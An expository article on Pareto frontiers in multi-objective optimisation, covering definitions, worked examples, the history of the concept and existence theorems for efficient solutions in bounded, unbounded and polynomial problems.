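# Pareto frontiers in multi-objective optimisation: existence, shape, trade-offs and computation

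## What a Pareto frontier is

A Pareto frontier is the set of best available compromises between several criteria. A result is on the frontier if no available option does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. The idea comes from economics and is now a standard tool in engineering and computer science. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) lists uses such as finding drugs that are potent, cheap to make and low in side effects, and balancing false positives against false negatives in machine learning.

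Suppose a traveller compares five flights to the same city and cares only about price and duration.

| Flight | Price (euros) | Duration (hours) | Flights no worse on both counts and better on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 9 | none |
| B | 180 | 6 | none |
| C | 340 | 7 | B, D, E |
| D | 310 | 4 | none |
| E | 310 | 5 | D |

She can find the flights worth considering by hand. She sorts the list by price, putting the shorter flight first when prices are equal, then works down it and keeps a flight only if it is shorter than every flight above it. She keeps A because it is the cheapest, B because it saves three hours for 60 euros more, and D because it is shorter still, at four hours. She drops E because it costs as much as D and takes an hour longer, and C because it is the most expensive flight and slower than three of the others. That leaves A, B and D, and switching between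 any two of them trades money against time.

### The definitions

The *feasible set* is the set of available options, here the five flights. An *objective* is a function that assigns each option a number, and by convention smaller is better. A quantity to be maximised, such as comfort, becomes an objective when its sign is reversed. The m objectives f1, …, fm give each option x an *objective vector* f(x), a list of m numbers. For flight B, this vector is (180, 6). The *attainable set* is the set of objective vectors of all feasible options.

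Option x *dominates* option y if fi(x) ≤ fi(y) for every objective i and fi(x) < fi(y) for at least one. An option is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no feasible option dominates it. It is *weakly efficient* if no feasible option is strictly better on every objective. Every efficient option is weakly efficient, but the converse is false. Flight E is weakly efficient because no flight is both strictly cheaper and strictly quicker, but it is not efficient because D dominates it. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) calls the vectors of all weakly efficient options the "weak Pareto front". "Weakly" has a different meaning when applied to dominance. In *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2026), for example, x weakly dominates y if it is no worse on any objective, so two options with identical vectors weakly dominate each other.

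The *Pareto set* is the set of efficient options, and the *Pareto frontier* (or front) is the set of vectors they produce. The two can differ in size. If a second airline offered a flight at 180 euros and six hours, the Pareto set would gain a member but the frontier would not change.

Whether an option is efficient depends on the other options and the objectives. A sixth flight at 170 euros and four hours would dominate B, C, D and E. If legroom were also an objective and E had the most, E would become efficient.

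Two reference points bound the frontier. The *ideal point* combines the best value of each objective over the frontier, and the *nadir point* combines the worst. For the flights, the ideal point is (120, 4) and the nadir point is (310, 9). C's price of 340 euros does not affect the nadir point because C is not efficient. No flight reaches the ideal point. If one did, it would dominate every flight with different objective values, and the frontier would be that single point.

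The ideal point is much easier to compute than the nadir point. According to *Effective anytime algorithm for multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems* (2024), the ideal point takes one ordinary minimisation per objective, whereas finding the nadir point without the whole frontier is in general very difficult. The nadir point is easier to find when there are only two objectives. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) uses the fact that the efficient option with the best value of one objective then has the frontier's worst value of the other. For example, the cheapest efficient flight is the slowest, and the fastest is the most expensive. This shortcut can fail with three objectives. Suppose there are four options, with the vectors (0, 2, 2), (2, 0, 2), (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 9). None dominates another, and the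 first three each minimise one objective. The worst third value among those three is 2, but the third coordinate of the nadir point is 9.

### The running example

A problem with one variable illustrates the definitions. The task is to choose a real number x to minimise both f1(x) = x² and f2(x) = (x − 2)². The first objective is smallest at x = 0 and the second at x = 2, so no choice of x is best for both. *Class Schaffer*, a documentation page for the MOEA Framework software library, cites J. D. Schaffer's 1984 doctoral thesis for this problem, and lecture slides from Purdue University pose it with x between −10 and 10. Both sources give the efficient options as the interval from 0 to 2.

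To prove this, first suppose x is negative. The option 0 is then strictly better on both objectives, since f1 falls from x² to 0 and f2 falls from above 4 to 4. If x is greater than 2, the option 2 is strictly better on both by the same argument, so every x outside the interval is dominated. Now take an x between 0 and 2, and suppose that some y is no worse than x on either objective. Because y² ≤ x², y is at most x. Because (y − 2)² ≤ (x − 2)², y is no further from 2 than x is, so y is at least x. Hence y = x, and nothing dominates x. The weakly efficient options form the same interval here, because every x outside it is strictly worse than 0 or 2 on both objectives.

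On the interval, √f1 = x and √f2 = 2 − x, so every point of the frontier satisfies √f1 + √f2 = 2. Conversely, every pair of non-negative numbers that satisfies this equation comes from the option x = √f1, so the frontier is exactly this curve. It runs from (0, 4) at x = 0 through (1, 1) at x = 1 to (4, 0) at x = 2. The attainable set extends beyond both ends, but the points there are not on the frontier. For instance, x = 3 gives (9, 1), which is worse than (4, 0) on both objectives. The ideal point is (0, 0) and the nadir point is (4, 4).

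Dividing both objectives by 4 turns the frontier into f2 = (1 − √f1)². *Visualizations of problem landscapes*, from numbbo, a project that benchmarks optimisation algorithms, gives the same curve for a problem with more variables, in which each objective is essentially the squared distance to its own centre. The Pareto set of that problem is a straight line between the two centres. The same page gives the area that the frontier dominates as five sixths of the square between the ideal and nadir points.

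### Why dominance leaves many pairs unranked

Emmerich and Deutz class dominance between vectors as a strict partial order, which means that it has two properties. No vector dominates itself, because dominance requires a strict improvement in at least one objective. And if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z, which follows from chaining the inequalities objective by objective. Dominance is not a total order, because it does not rank every pair of different vectors the way "lower than" ranks every pair of different prices.

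Dominance ranks four of the ten pairs of flights: B, D and E each dominate C, and D dominates E. In the running example, it ranks no two points in the interval from 0 to 2. An efficient option need not dominate the inefficient ones. A is on the frontier and C is not, but A takes two hours longer than C, so neither dominates the other.

Dominance tends to become rarer as objectives are added. If an independent toss of a fair coin decided which of two options was better on each of m objectives, one option would dominate the other with probability 2^(1−m), which is one half for two objectives and 1 in 512 for ten. Real objectives are seldom independent, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

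A problem with several objectives can have infinitely many efficient options whose vectors are far apart, as the running example does, whereas all the minimisers of a single objective share one value. Sometimes every option is efficient, as when two people divide a fixed sum of money and each wants as much as possible, since whatever one gains the other loses.

A problem can also have no efficient option. A finite list always has at least one, because we can start at any option and keep moving to one that dominates the current one. Dominance is transitive, so we never return to an earlier option, and the moves must end at an efficient one. In an infinite feasible set the moves may never end, and if every option is dominated by another, the frontier is empty.

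### Origin of the idea

The idea is much older than its name. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), considered two people bargaining over a contract and defined the "contract-curve" as the terms from which no small step benefits both. In one of his cases, the contract has a single variable and the two parties' utilities peak at different values of it. The contract-curve is then the stretch between the peaks, as in the running example but with maximising in place of minimising. Vilfredo Pareto developed his own version in stages. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces it from a first attempt in 1894, which was criticised for adding up the satisfactions of different people, to his manual of 1906. In the manual, a society is at its maximum when any small move benefits some members and harms others. Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient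 Allocation of Resources*, applied the idea to production and dropped the restriction to small moves. In his definition, a set of commodity flows is efficient if no other attainable set has at least as much of every good and more of one. Kuhn and Tucker (1951), in *Nonlinear Programming*, extended this to maximising several functions at once, and singled out "proper" solutions to exclude points where a gain on one function requires almost no loss on another. These three founders of the mathematical theory did not use Pareto's name for it. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, traces the phrase Pareto "optimum" to a 1950 book on welfare economics by I. M. D. Little. As far as he could find, the term first appeared in articles on optimisation in 1970. Other names were already established by then, which is why "efficient", "nondominated", "noninferior", "admissible"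 and "Pareto optimal" all mean the same thing today.

### Choosing from the frontier

Efficiency rules out some options but does not determine which of the rest to choose. The traveller can rule out C and E, but whether she should take A, B or D depends on how much an hour is worth to her, which is not in the table of flights. B saves three hours over A and costs 60 euros more, or 20 euros per hour saved. D saves another two hours for another 130 euros, or 65 euros per hour saved. If she values an hour at less than 20 euros, she should take A; between 20 and 65 euros, B; and above 65 euros, D. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish methods by whether the chooser supplies such preferences before, during or after the search for efficient options.

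Choosing a point on the frontier is harder when the objectives are the interests of different people. Edgeworth wrote in *Mathematical Psychics* that the choice among the contracts on his curve "is arbitrary in the absence of arbitration", because the two parties want to move in opposite directions along the whole curve. Efficiency does not establish fairness either. If two people share 100 euros, giving everything to one of them is as efficient as an equal split. Giving each of them 49 euros and discarding the other two is inefficient, because 50 each would be better for both. Many people would still prefer this to giving one person everything, and neither of those two divisions dominates the other.

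Koopmans began by separating the efficient use of resources in production from the most desirable distribution of goods or income, and confined his paper to production. Pareto had taken up the subject hoping to show that a liberal economy was superior, but by 1906, according to Mornati, he had concluded that pure economics could not decide between free competition and collectivism. In *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency*, Berthonnet and Delclite (2015) examined 10,000 publications and found that economists have gradually replaced "Pareto-optimality" with "Pareto-efficiency" since the 1970s. Berthonnet and Delclite interpret the change as a shift from recommending outcomes to describing them.

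Knowledge about frontiers comes from proofs, controlled experiments, and observation of real data and real choosers. A proof such as the one for the interval from 0 to 2 covers every problem that meets its assumptions. In an experiment, researchers run an algorithm or train a model on a problem they set up themselves, often one with a known frontier, and measure how close the results come to that frontier. With real data, the true frontier is usually unknown, so researchers estimate it from the options that people happened to try. Studies of choosers record which option people pick from several efficient ones.

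## When a frontier is guaranteed to exist and how it can be empty

Discarding dominated options makes sense only if efficient ones remain, and only if each discarded option has an efficient replacement that is at least as good. Every finite list meets both requirements, but an infinite set can fail either. The usual safeguard is compactness, which prevents improvements from continuing without bound or approaching a limit outside the set.

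### Finite lists

In a finite list of N options, moving repeatedly to an option that dominates the current one always ends at an efficient option, after at most N − 1 moves. From flight C, for example, the traveller can move to E and then to D, or straight to B, and both D and B are efficient.

This argument also shows that every option on a finite list is either efficient or dominated by an efficient option. If the starting option isn't efficient, the final option dominates it, because dominance is transitive. This result is called the *domination property*, or external stability. The traveller can therefore safely ignore every flight off the frontier, because at least one of A, B and D is at least as good on both counts.

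### Improvement without end

With infinitely many options, a chooser may be able to keep improving forever. Suppose the attainable set consists of all vectors with y1 > 0, y2 > 0 and y1 + y2 > 1, which is the region above a slanted edge, excluding the edge itself. From any vector in the region, she can lower both coordinates a little and stay inside. Starting at (1, 1), she could move to (0.75, 0.75), then to (0.625, 0.625), and keep halving the distance to (0.5, 0.5) without ever reaching that point, which lies on the excluded edge. No vector in the region is efficient, or even weakly efficient. The same is true of every open set, since each of its points has room around it in all directions.

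This kind of emptiness matters little in practice. At a vector with y1 + y2 = 1.001, any move that worsens neither objective improves each by less than 0.001, so the chooser can stop there and lose almost nothing. Adding the missing edge to the region would make that edge the frontier.

The failure is more serious when x can be any real number and f(x) = (x, x). Replacing any x by x − 1 improves both objectives by 1. The possible gains have no limit, so no x is even close to optimal. In a practical problem, this would suggest that the model lacks a constraint.

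Reversing one sign, so that f(x) = (x, −x), makes every option efficient, because any change in x that lowers one objective raises the other by the same amount. The frontier is the whole line y1 + y2 = 0, even though neither objective has a minimum and the problem has no ideal point.

A problem can also have many weakly efficient options and no efficient ones. Consider minimising f1(x) = max(x, 0) and f2(x) = max(−x, 0) over all real numbers except 0. Every option scores 0 on one objective, which is the lowest possible value, so no option is strictly better than another on both. But halving x always improves the other objective and leaves the first at 0, so no option is efficient, though x = 0 would be if it were allowed.

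Jumps in the objectives can leave the frontier empty, just as gaps in the feasible set can. Let x range over [0, 1], and let both objectives equal x, except at x = 0, where both equal 1. Smaller positive values of x are always better, but x = 0, the limit of these improvements, gives the worst possible result.

### One compact section is enough

The *section* of the attainable set at a vector c is the part that is at least as good as c on every objective. The vector c is the section's corner and need not be attainable. A set of vectors is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and *compact* if it is also bounded. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains a minimum.

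The main existence theorem is that if some section is non-empty and compact, the attainable set contains an efficient vector that is at least as good as the section's corner. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh (2015), in *Existence, proper Pareto reducibility, and connectedness in multi-objective optimization*, gave a short proof that minimises the sum of the objectives over the section. The same proof works with any positive weights:

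1. Choose positive weights w1, …, wm and consider the weighted sum w1y1 + … + wmym. It is continuous, so it attains a minimum over the section at some vector y*.
2. Because y* lies in the section, it is at least as good as the corner c on every objective.
3. Suppose that some attainable vector y dominates y*. Then y is no worse than y* on any objective, and y* is no worse than c, so y also lies in the section.
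4. Since y is no larger than y* in any coordinate and smaller in at least one, and all the weights are positive, y has a smaller weighted sum than y*. This contradicts the choice of y*, so nothing dominates y*.

By step 3, searching the section is enough, because any vector that dominates y* would also be in the section. So y* is efficient in the whole attainable set. In *Vector Optimization*, Luc (1999) proves the same fact for more general ways of ordering vectors.

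In the running example, the option x = 3 gives the vector (9, 1). The options at least as good as it satisfy x² ≤ 9 and (x − 2)² ≤ 1, so they form the interval from 1 to 3, and their vectors form a compact section. With equal weights, the sum x² + (x − 2)² is smallest at x = 1, which gives (1, 1). If the second objective has three times the weight of the first, the minimum moves to x = 1.5, which gives (2.25, 0.25). Both vectors are efficient and dominate (9, 1).

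The weights must be positive. The section of the flights at (310, 5) contains only D and E, which have the same price. If duration has zero weight, they tie, and the minimisation may return E even though D dominates it.

The theorem explains the earlier examples. For the region with the missing edge, the section at (1, 1) is a triangle without its longest side, so it is bounded but not closed. For f(x) = (x, x), the section at (0, 0) is the half of the diagonal running down from the origin, so it is closed but not bounded. For f(x) = (x, −x), the section at (1, 1) is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), which is compact.

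An attainable set has an efficient vector exactly when it has a non-empty compact section. The condition is necessary because, as Kim, Mordukhovich and colleagues (2018) point out in *Existence of Efficient and Properly Efficient Solutions*, the section at an efficient vector contains only that vector, and a single vector is a compact set. Checking that a section contains only its corner amounts to checking that the corner is efficient, so the theorem is most helpful when there is a larger section that is easily seen to be compact.

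### Continuous objectives on a compact set

The theorem implies the most familiar existence result, that an efficient option exists whenever the feasible set is non-empty and compact and all the objectives are continuous. Continuous functions map compact sets to compact sets, so the attainable set is compact. Each section is the part of the attainable set that satisfies some inequalities of the form yi ≤ ci, so it is compact too. Taking the corner to be the vector of any feasible option then gives an efficient option at least as good as that one. The corollary does not cover the running example, whose feasible set is the whole real line, but the theorem does, because a bound on x² keeps x in a bounded interval.

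Continuity can be relaxed to *lower semicontinuity*, which means that wherever an objective jumps, it takes the lower value. A production cost of 0 for making nothing and 1 + x for making a positive amount x has this property, but the earlier objectives that jumped up to 1 at x = 0 do not.

*Solution concepts in vector optimization* (Heyde and Löhne, 2008) uses a still weaker condition called level closedness. For every vector c, the options at least as good as c on all objectives must form a closed set. The paper gives the example of a function equal to (1, 0) when x ≥ 0 and (0, −1/x) when x < 0. Its first objective jumps the wrong way at x = 0, from 0 up to 1. But the second grows without limit as x approaches 0 from the left, so any cap on it excludes the options just to the left of the jump.

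The proof by minimising a sum still works under this weaker condition. If we restrict the options to those at least as good as some corner c and then lower the cap on one objective, the remaining options are those at least as good as a new corner, so they also form a closed set. Each objective is therefore lower semicontinuous on the set of options at least as good as c. If the feasible set is compact, the sum attains its minimum on that set, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

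### Why existence is not enough

An efficient option may exist and still be of little use. Heyde and Löhne consider the attainable set consisting of the vector (100, 0) and all vectors with y1 > 0, y2 > 0 and y1 + 100y2 > 100. The vector (100, 0) is efficient because every other vector has a second coordinate above 0. It is the only efficient vector because the rest of the set excludes its edge, so any vector there can be improved slightly.

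The vector (1, 1) is attainable, since 1 + 100 > 100. It is not efficient, but no efficient vector dominates it, because the only efficient vector, (100, 0), is 99 units worse on the first objective. Someone who looked only at the frontier would have to accept (100, 0) and would miss an option that is one unit worse on the second objective but 99 units better on the first. The existence theorem applies here only because the section at (100, 0) is a single point. The section at (1, 1) is not closed, so the theorem does not guarantee an efficient replacement for (1, 1).

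This suggests a stronger condition, that the section at every attainable vector is compact. The theorem then applies with any feasible option's vector as the corner and gives an efficient option at least as good, so the domination property holds. Roger Hartley introduced this condition in 1978 as cone-compactness. The cone is the set of all vectors at least as good as a given one, which for two objectives is the quarter-plane below and to the left of it. Terminology varies. Sterna-Karwat, in *Note on convex cones in topological vector spaces* (1987), calls a set "C-compact" if it has one non-empty compact section, which guarantees existence but not the domination property. Henig, in *The domination property in multicriteria optimization* (1986), also derived the domination property from a condition sufficient for existence, using generalised forms of semicontinuity.

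Compact sections are sufficient for the domination property but not necessary. Consider the vectors (1/n, 1/n) and (−1/n, 1/n) for n = 1, 2, 3, .... Every vector (−1/n, 1/n) is efficient, because a smaller second coordinate always comes with a larger first one. Each also dominates its partner (1/n, 1/n), so the domination property holds. But the section at (1, 1) contains vectors that converge to (0, 0), which is missing, so the section is not closed and therefore not compact.

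A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh prove that if a closed convex attainable set has even one efficient vector, it has the domination property. If one of its sections were unbounded, that section would contain a half-line along which no objective gets worse and at least one improves without limit. A closed convex set that contains such a half-line contains a parallel one starting from each of its points. Every vector would then be dominated by another, so none would be efficient. If the set has an efficient vector, all its sections must therefore be bounded, and so compact.

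This result covers linear objectives on a feasible set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, because the attainable set is then closed and convex. The result can fail if the attainable set is not closed, as with the set containing the isolated vector (100, 0), which is convex. It can also fail if the set is closed but not convex. An example is the set of vectors (0, −t) for all t ≥ 0, together with (−1, 1). Its only efficient vector is (−1, 1), which dominates none of the others, and any vector (0, −t) can be improved by increasing t.

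### Heyde and Löhne's definition of a solution

The domination property can also be stricter than a practical chooser would want. Heyde and Löhne illustrate this with the set y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0, y1 + y2 ≥ 1 after removing the single vector (0, 1). The efficient vectors are those on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), except the removed endpoint. The vector (0, 2) is attainable, and any vector that dominates it must have first coordinate 0 and second coordinate between 1 and 2. None of those is efficient, because a slightly lower second coordinate is always attainable, so the domination property fails. But the efficient vector (0.001, 0.999) is only 0.001 worse than (0, 2) on the first objective and more than 1 better on the second, so almost anyone would prefer it.

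Heyde and Löhne separate this harmless failure from the serious one at (100, 0) by using the infimum, or greatest lower bound. In ordinary minimisation, a solution is an option at which the objective attains its infimum. A set of vectors also has an infimum, whose coordinates are the greatest lower bounds of the separate objectives, but a single option rarely attains it. In the running example the infimum is (0, 0), and no x gives that vector. They therefore let a set of options attain the infimum jointly. A set of efficient options counts as a solution if it produces every vector on the frontier and has the same infimum as the whole feasible set.

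This rules out (100, 0), because the infimum of that attainable set is (0, 0) and the infimum of its frontier is (100, 0). But comparing infima coordinate by coordinate is too crude a test, as Heyde and Löhne show with the union of two regions. The first contains the vectors with y1 > 0, y2 > 0 and y1 + y2 > 1, and the second those with y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0 and y1 + y2 ≥ 2. The only efficient vectors are (0, 2) and (2, 0), and they pass the test because their infimum is (0, 0), the same as for the whole set. Yet (0.6, 0.6) is attainable, and each efficient vector is worse than it by 1.4 in one coordinate.

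Heyde and Löhne address this by comparing regions instead of single vectors. The region for a set of vectors contains every vector that is equal to or worse than some member of the set, along with all limits of such vectors. A region counts as better than any other region it contains. Under this ordering, the regions form a complete lattice, meaning that every family of regions has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The greatest lower bound is the union of the family together with its limit points. Heyde and Löhne mostly work with the lower edges of these regions, which carry the same information.

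The frontier attains the infimum in this lattice if its region equals that of the whole attainable set. When all the values are finite, this is equivalent to requiring that, for every feasible option and every tolerance δ > 0, some efficient option is at most δ worse on each objective. The domination property is the same requirement with δ = 0. The table applies both tests to the examples.

| Attainable set | Efficient vectors | Domination property | Solution as defined by Heyde and Löhne |
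|---|---|---|---|
| y1 > 0, y2 > 0, y1 + y2 > 1 | none | fails | none |
| y1 > 0, y2 > 0, y1 + 100y2 > 100, plus (100, 0) | (100, 0) | fails | none |
| y1 > 0, y2 > 0, y1 + y2 > 1, plus all y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0, y1 + y2 ≥ 2 | (0, 2) and (2, 0) | fails | none |
| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0, y1 + y2 ≥ 1, without (0, 1) | segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), without (0, 1) | fails | exists |
| y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0, y1 + y2 ≥ 1 | whole segment | holds | exists |

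The new definition ensures that a solution gives a useful set to choose from, which the existence of efficient options alone does not. Heyde and Löhne prove that the standard existence result still holds, so a solution exists whenever the feasible set is non-empty and compact and the objectives are level closed. The definition does not help when the frontier is empty, because a solution must consist of efficient options. For the region with the missing edge, a chooser still has to settle for an approximation.

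Heyde and Löhne also define a "mild solution", which may omit part of the frontier if it still attains the same infimum. In their example, the attainable vectors are those with y1 > 0, y2 > 0 and y1 + y2 ≥ 1, plus those with y1 = 0 and y2 ≥ 2. The vector (0, 2) is efficient because no other vector with first coordinate 0 has a lower second coordinate. A mild solution may omit it, since efficient vectors such as (0.001, 0.999) are almost as good on the first objective and much better on the second. If the attainable vectors, together with every vector worse than at least one of them, form a closed set, a mild solution can omit only vectors that are limits of the ones it keeps.

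### Existence from the order alone

Minimising a sum requires numerical objectives, but an older method of proof uses only the order. In effect, it continues the finite argument past infinitely many moves. A *chain* is a set of vectors in which one of any two different members dominates the other. A lower bound of a chain is a vector at least as good as every member. Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, implies that a non-empty attainable set has an efficient vector if every chain in it has a lower bound in the set. Applying the lemma to each section also gives the domination property.

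The lower bound must be attainable. In the region with the missing edge, the vectors (0.75, 0.75), (0.625, 0.625) and so on form a chain. Any lower bound of this chain has both coordinates at most 0.5, so it lies outside the region. For f(x) = (x, x), the chain (−1, −1), (−2, −2) and so on has no lower bound anywhere.

Heyde and Löhne use Zorn's lemma to prove the domination property for a compact feasible set and level-closed objectives whose values may lie in any partially ordered set. For each member w of a chain, the options that are at least as good as w form a closed set. Any finite number of these sets have an option in common, because a finite chain has a best member, and the option that produces it belongs to all of them. Since the feasible set is compact, it follows that all the sets share at least one option. That option is at least as good as every member of the chain, so its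 value is the lower bound that Zorn's lemma requires.

According to Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh, standard textbooks used Zorn's lemma even to prove the theorem about one compact section, although minimising a sum is enough. The lemma is more useful in general spaces. Borwein, in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient Points* (1983), proved existence theorems for compact sets in linear spaces and compared them with the axiom of choice. In these theorems, a convex cone other than the usual one can determine which changes count as improvements. Sterna-Karwat reports that Hartley's existence theorem holds for every convex cone in finite dimensions, while Borwein's extension to infinite dimensions requires the cone to be closed.

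In 1980, H. W. Corley published a weaker condition than Hartley's, called semicompactness. It is usually defined by covering the attainable set with open sets of a particular form, but it can also be stated in terms of the order. For any collection of attainable vectors, if every finite part has an attainable vector at least as good as all its members, then the whole collection must have one too. Every finite part of a chain has a best member, so semicompactness gives every chain a lower bound, and Zorn's lemma then implies that the frontier is not empty. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh prove that semicompactness also implies the domination property.

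The set containing the origin and all vectors with two positive coordinates satisfies Corley's condition but not Hartley's. Its section at (1, 1) is not closed, because it lacks the points on the axes near the origin. Corley's condition holds because the origin is at least as good as every other vector. Corley's condition is not necessary for the domination property either, since the vectors (1/n, 1/n) and (−1/n, 1/n), for positive integers n, have the property but fail the condition. Any finite number of the vectors (1/n, 1/n) have an attainable lower bound, but all of them together do not, because the bound's second coordinate would have to be 0 or less and every vector in the set has a positive one.

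Luc shows that, for any ordering defined by a convex cone, an efficient vector exists exactly when some non-empty section contains a lower bound for every decreasing family of its members. This chain condition can be hard to verify directly, as can the condition that some section be compact. When the feasible set is unbounded, Kim and colleagues instead show that a bounded section is compact by using properties of the objectives far from the origin, including Palais–Smale conditions.

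## Existence when the options are unbounded or infinite-dimensional

Many feasible sets are not compact. A regression coefficient can be any real number, a production plan may have no upper limit, and a schedule with no end date contains infinitely many choices. Whether a Pareto optimal point exists then depends on how the objectives behave far from the origin. Until we turn to infinite-dimensional problems, we assume that the feasible set is closed and the objectives are continuous.

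### A bounded section is necessary but not sufficient

If a problem has an efficient option, it has at least one non-empty bounded section, because the section at an efficient vector contains only that vector. No point in a section exceeds the section's corner in any objective, so the section is bounded if every objective is bounded below on it.

Bounded sections alone do not guarantee that an efficient option exists. Let both objectives equal x² + (xy − 1)², where x and y can be any real numbers. This expression is never negative, so every section is bounded. It is also never 0, because the first term is 0 only when x = 0, and the second term is then 1. For a fixed y, the best x is y/(y² + 1), which gives the value 1/(y² + 1). This value is 1/101 at y = 10 and 1/10,001 at y = 100, and it approaches 0 as y grows. Any option can therefore be improved on by taking a large enough y and the best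 x for it, so no option is even weakly efficient. The feasible set is closed and the objectives are continuous, but their values approach 0 only when the size of y grows without bound.

### Ruling out escape to infinity

Kim and colleagues compare several conditions that forbid this kind of escape. Each applies at a chosen attainable vector c.

*Properness* requires that whenever a sequence of options at least as good as c moves off to infinity, its objective vectors also grow without limit. If the section at c is bounded, the vectors cannot grow without limit, so properness then means that the options at least as good as c form a bounded set.

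The *Palais–Smale condition* uses the gradients of the objectives. For smooth objectives without constraints, let ν(x) be the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients at x. If ν(x) = 0, the option is stationary, meaning that no direction improves every objective to first order. If ν(x) is small, no direction improves all of them quickly. With constraints, the definition of ν also accounts for boundaries that block movement. The condition holds at c if no sequence of options at least as good as c moves off to infinity while its objective vectors converge and ν tends to 0. A weak version excludes only those sequences for which ν(x) times the distance of x from the origin also tends to 0.

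*M-tameness* is a condition on options that are stationary among all options at the same distance from the origin. It holds at c if no sequence of such options, all at least as good as c, goes to infinity while its objective vectors converge.

The example x² + (xy − 1)² violates all these conditions. At y = n and x = n/(n² + 1), the gradient has length 2n/(n² + 1)², which tends to 0 even after multiplication by the distance from the origin, about n. M-tameness fails because the values of the best options on larger and larger circles around the origin tend to 0.

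Kim and colleagues prove that if the section at c is bounded, properness, M-tameness and both versions of the Palais–Smale condition are equivalent. Any one of these conditions makes the section compact, so an efficient option exists. The theorem applies to objectives with kinks, provided their steepness is limited near each point.

Properness implies the other conditions because they only restrict escaping sequences, which properness rules out. Conversely, if properness fails, the proof fixes a vector outside the section and considers a series of growing spheres. On each sphere, among the options at least as good as c, it picks the one whose objective vector is closest to the fixed vector. These options violate M-tameness. The proof then shows that the weak Palais–Smale condition also fails, using Ekeland's variational principle, which gives an almost stationary point near any point that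 almost minimises a function.

The equivalence can fail without a bounded section. For example, the single objective x + y satisfies the Palais–Smale condition because its gradient is the same non-zero vector everywhere, but it is not proper because it is constant along whole lines. It also has no minimum.

These conditions are stronger than necessary for an efficient option to exist. If both objectives equal sin x, efficient options exist, but the minimum value −1 recurs at arbitrarily large x, so a sequence of stationary options can escape to infinity. Kim and colleagues also show that an efficient option exists if and only if some attainable c has a bounded section and every vector approached by a near-stationary escaping sequence is also the vector of a stationary option at least as good as c. The sin x example meets this criterion because a stationary option attains the limit −1, whereas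 x² + (xy − 1)² fails it because no option attains the limit 0.

Weakly efficient options can exist without a bounded section. With objectives x and y² on the whole plane, the first objective falls without limit in every non-empty section, so no option is efficient. But every option with y = 0 is weakly efficient, because y² is already at its minimum. In *Existence of Weak Pareto Efficient Solutions of a Vector Optimization Problem*, Liu, Li and Mastroeni (2024) prove that, in general, a weakly efficient option exists if and only if there is some option z from which at least one objective cannot be improved without worsening another. They start at a weakly efficient option and try to improve the objectives one at a time without worsening the rest. If all m steps succeeded, the last option would be strictly better than the first on every objective, which is impossible.

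### Polynomial objectives

Checking every escaping sequence is laborious, but for polynomials it is often enough to check the exponents and coefficients. *Pareto Optimality under Nondegeneracy at Infinity* (Jiao, Lee and Pham, 2026) studies polynomial objectives on closed, unbounded sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities, and imposes two conditions.

The objectives are *convenient* if each contains a pure power of every variable, such as x² or 3y. For example, x⁴ + y² is convenient, but x² + (xy − 1)² is not, because every term that contains y also contains x.

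*Nondegeneracy at infinity* concerns the terms that dominate far from the origin. When the variables change at various power rates, for instance with y growing like t and x shrinking like 1/t, some terms in each objective outgrow the others and form its dominant part. Objectives on the whole space are degenerate if, for some choice of rates, there is a point where the growing dominant parts of one or more objectives are all zero, a sum of their gradients with positive weights is also zero, and every variable in those parts is non-zero. At such a point the leading terms cancel and no longer determine what happens far away. The objectives are nondegenerate if no choice of rates gives such a point. For constrained problems, the definition also accounts for the directions perpendicular to the boundary.

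Neither condition is enough on its own. The earlier counterexample is nondegenerate but not convenient. Replacing x by x + y in it gives (x + y)² + ((x + y)y − 1)², which Jiao and colleagues use as an example. This new polynomial is convenient, since it contains x² and y⁴, but it still approaches 0 without reaching it. It is degenerate because its dominant part when x and y grow at the same rate, y²(x + y)², vanishes together with its gradient along the line x = −y. The options whose values tend to 0 go to infinity close to that line.

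For convenient objectives that are nondegenerate at infinity, Jiao and colleagues prove that an efficient option exists exactly when a weakly efficient one does, and exactly when the largest of the objectives, max(f1, …, fm), is bounded below. In any problem, the existence of a weakly efficient option z implies this bound, because every option has at least one objective value no smaller than z's, so the largest objective never falls below the smallest coordinate of f(z). The converse needs both conditions on the objectives. Under them, if the largest objective is bounded below, it exceeds a fixed positive multiple of the distance from the origin at all points far enough away. Every section is then compact, so an efficient option exists and the domination property holds.

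The individual objectives need not be bounded below. One of the paper's examples is the problem of minimising 3x + 4y and 25(x² + y²) over the plane. The first objective is unbounded below, but the second is never negative, so the larger of the two is always at least 0. The attainable set consists of all vectors whose second coordinate is at least the square of the first. The frontier is the half of the parabola on which the first coordinate is at most 0, and the efficient options form a ray from the origin in the direction (−3, −4).

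Without convenience, the equivalence can fail, as it does for x and y². The domination property can fail too. With objectives x² and (xy − 1)², the attainable set consists of (0, 1) and all vectors with a positive first coordinate and a non-negative second one. Only (0, 1) is efficient, and it does not dominate (0.01, 0), which is attained at x = 0.1, y = 10. The equally weighted sum, x² + (xy − 1)², has no minimiser.

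Jiao and colleagues prove that nondegenerate polynomials stay nondegenerate under small enough changes to their coefficients, provided each objective changes only in terms whose exponents lie in its *Newton polyhedron*, the convex hull of the exponents already present. The nondegenerate polynomials therefore form an open set under such changes. The proof is by contradiction. If arbitrarily small changes could cause degeneracy, the points where it occurs could be chosen to lie along a smooth curve as the changes shrink to zero, and the leading terms along that curve would show that the original polynomials were already degenerate. The result does not cover new terms outside the polyhedron, such as higher powers.

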